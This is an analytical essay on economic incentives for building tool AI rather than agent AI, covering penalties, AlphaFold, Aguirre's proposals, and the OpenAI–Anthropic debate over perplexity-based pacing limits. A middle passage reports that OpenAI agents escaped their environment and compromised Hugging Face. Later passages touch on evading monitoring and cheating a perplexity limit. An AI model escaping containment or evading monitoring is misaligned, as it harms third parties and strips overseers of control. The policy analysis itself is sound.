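If the rival builds a tool, the firm earns 4 with an agent and 3 with a tool. If the rival builds an agent, the firm earns 1 with an agent and nothing with a tool. The firm earns more with an agent either way, and so does its rival, so both build agents and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had built tools. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

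A penalty of 2 on every agent changes the bottom row to 2 and −1. The firm then does better with a tool whatever its rival does. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, since without a penalty a firm gains exactly 1 by switching from a tool to an agent.

The numbers are invented, and the example depends on both firms earning less when they both build agents than when they both build tools. That could happen if accidents or a price war cut their profits. If other people suffered most of the harm from accidents, both firms might earn more from agents than from tools, and neither would want a limit. Firms would also have no dilemma if agents were so unreliable that customers preferred tools.

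OpenAI argues that AI companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

### What could supply the penalty?

Courts could supply it by making firms pay for the harm their agents do. On average, a firm would then expect to pay

expected penalty = chance of harm × chance that the firm has to pay × amount it pays.

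In the example, a penalty of 2 is $20 million a year. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each year of causing $400 million of damage, and the victims have a 50% chance of winning their case. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 × $400 million, or $20 million. But a firm with only $100 million can't pay more than that. Its expected penalty is $5 million, or 0.5 in the table's units, so it would still build the agent.

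Compulsory insurance could solve this problem. An insurer that expected to pay out $20 million a year would have to charge at least that much, however little money the firm had. This would favour tools only if insurers charged less for them than for agents. Insurers would also have to estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened, and some disasters could be too large for any insurer to cover.

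Regulators could charge for a licence, require expensive tests or fine firms that build prohibited agents. Fines work only if regulators are likely to catch offenders. If they caught one offender in ten and fined it $100 million, the expected penalty would be $10 million, which would only cancel out a $10 million gain from building an agent.

All these measures have to apply to every serious competitor. A firm that could build agents in a country without a penalty would earn 4 and leave its more cautious rival with nothing. Governments may also hesitate to impose a penalty. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, observes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

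### Where tools can compete

AlphaFold shows that a tool can be very valuable without acting. It only predicts protein structures, and biologists decide which proteins to look up and what to do with the predictions. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on it.

Amdahl's law helps explain why AlphaFold didn't have to become an agent to be useful. If a biologist spends an hour studying a predicted structure and then two months on laboratory experiments, cutting out that hour would save almost no time. Gwern's argument is strongest when human approval is the slowest step, as in trading, and much weaker when the slowest step is growing cells, running a clinical trial or getting planning permission. An agent might eventually run the laboratory as well, but it would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

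AlphaFold's developers also had advantages that most product developers lack: a precisely defined problem and a large public collection of protein structures measured over decades. Its success is good evidence that specialized tools will keep a market, but because of those advantages it does little to show that a tool could compete with an agent at running a company's accounts or managing a building project.

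The damage that mistakes cause also favours tools. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment in 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models. It later said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted by Constantin). An accident like this penalizes the firm that built the agent, but probably too little, because it also harms another company and rivals benefit from the pause.

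OpenAI has also become more cautious about how much it wants to automate. In October 2025, it aimed to build an AI that could do research on its own by March 2028. In June 2026, Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that by then AI might do a significant fraction of the company's research alongside human researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* describes this change and notes that the reasons could be technical or social. Under the new plan, OpenAI would still use very capable agents.

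Companies sometimes hold back even when the two-firm example suggests they wouldn't. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because it was worried about AI improving itself. But a short delay is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up agents, which neither company has proposed.

### Limiting the combination of abilities

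Some people want governments to ensure that the most powerful AI remains a tool, including the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, both co-founders of the Future of Life Institute. Sytsma cites Tegmark as an advocate of controllable tools that could improve health care without the dangers of unrestricted AI.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would restrict that combination and allow systems that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold is highly intelligent at one task but has little autonomy or generality. A self-driving car is autonomous and good at driving, but it can't do much else. He would also allow a general, intelligent system that answered questions but didn't act by itself.

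One of Aguirre's suggestions would create the kind of penalty the two firms need. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face *strict liability*, which means paying for harm even if nobody can prove they were careless. Lighter rules would apply to systems that were clearly weak, narrow or passive, so a firm could reduce its legal risk by building a tool.

Aguirre's proposed rule would be hard to apply to general models, because a customer can add autonomy with a scaffold after buying one. Regulators would have to assess the whole system and decide whether the developer, the customer or both should pay. They would also have to decide how much autonomy is too much, when people already give agents whole jobs but keep control of the goals. But the rule has the advantage of targeting agency directly, which leaves developers a legal way to keep increasing capability.

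### Limits based on text prediction

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree not to cross certain limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He wanted to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. If a model always gives a probability of 1/4 to the word that comes next, its perplexity is 4. Developers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called *pretraining loss*, instead.

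Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea on 30 November. As Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal but warned that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore make its models far more capable without approaching the limit. The table gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as Faisal reports them. The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

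| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

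Kaplan also argues that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Ifeng's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) adds that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Capability gained through reinforcement learning on long tasks may be harder to separate from agency, because this training is more likely than pretraining to produce goals. Limiting only pretraining would therefore restrict the safer source of capability and leave the riskier one unrestricted.

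A limit on prediction could even stop Scientist AI, because LawZero's Predictor would have to be excellent at predicting its data and might reach the limit early. A company could take a weaker pretrained model that stayed within the limit and train it intensively to finish long tasks. That system might be less capable overall than the Predictor, but it would have much more agency.

How far companies could get this way is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers from OpenAI's data that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the stages after pretraining. Since then, pretraining has been improving quickly again. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them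 into superhuman AI researchers.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the limit, because it would slow progress and companies could add other restrictions later. They accept that a company could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it would assign zero probability to words containing that letter. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

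Kaplan would add three other measures: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first would also count capability gained through reinforcement learning, but it would not distinguish a capable tool from an equally capable agent. The second is more relevant to tool AI, although a model can have this ability without any goal that would lead it to evade monitoring. To favour tools, companies would also have to limit how much a model is rewarded for its effects on the world, and neither OpenAI's proposal nor Kaplan's reply includes such a limit.
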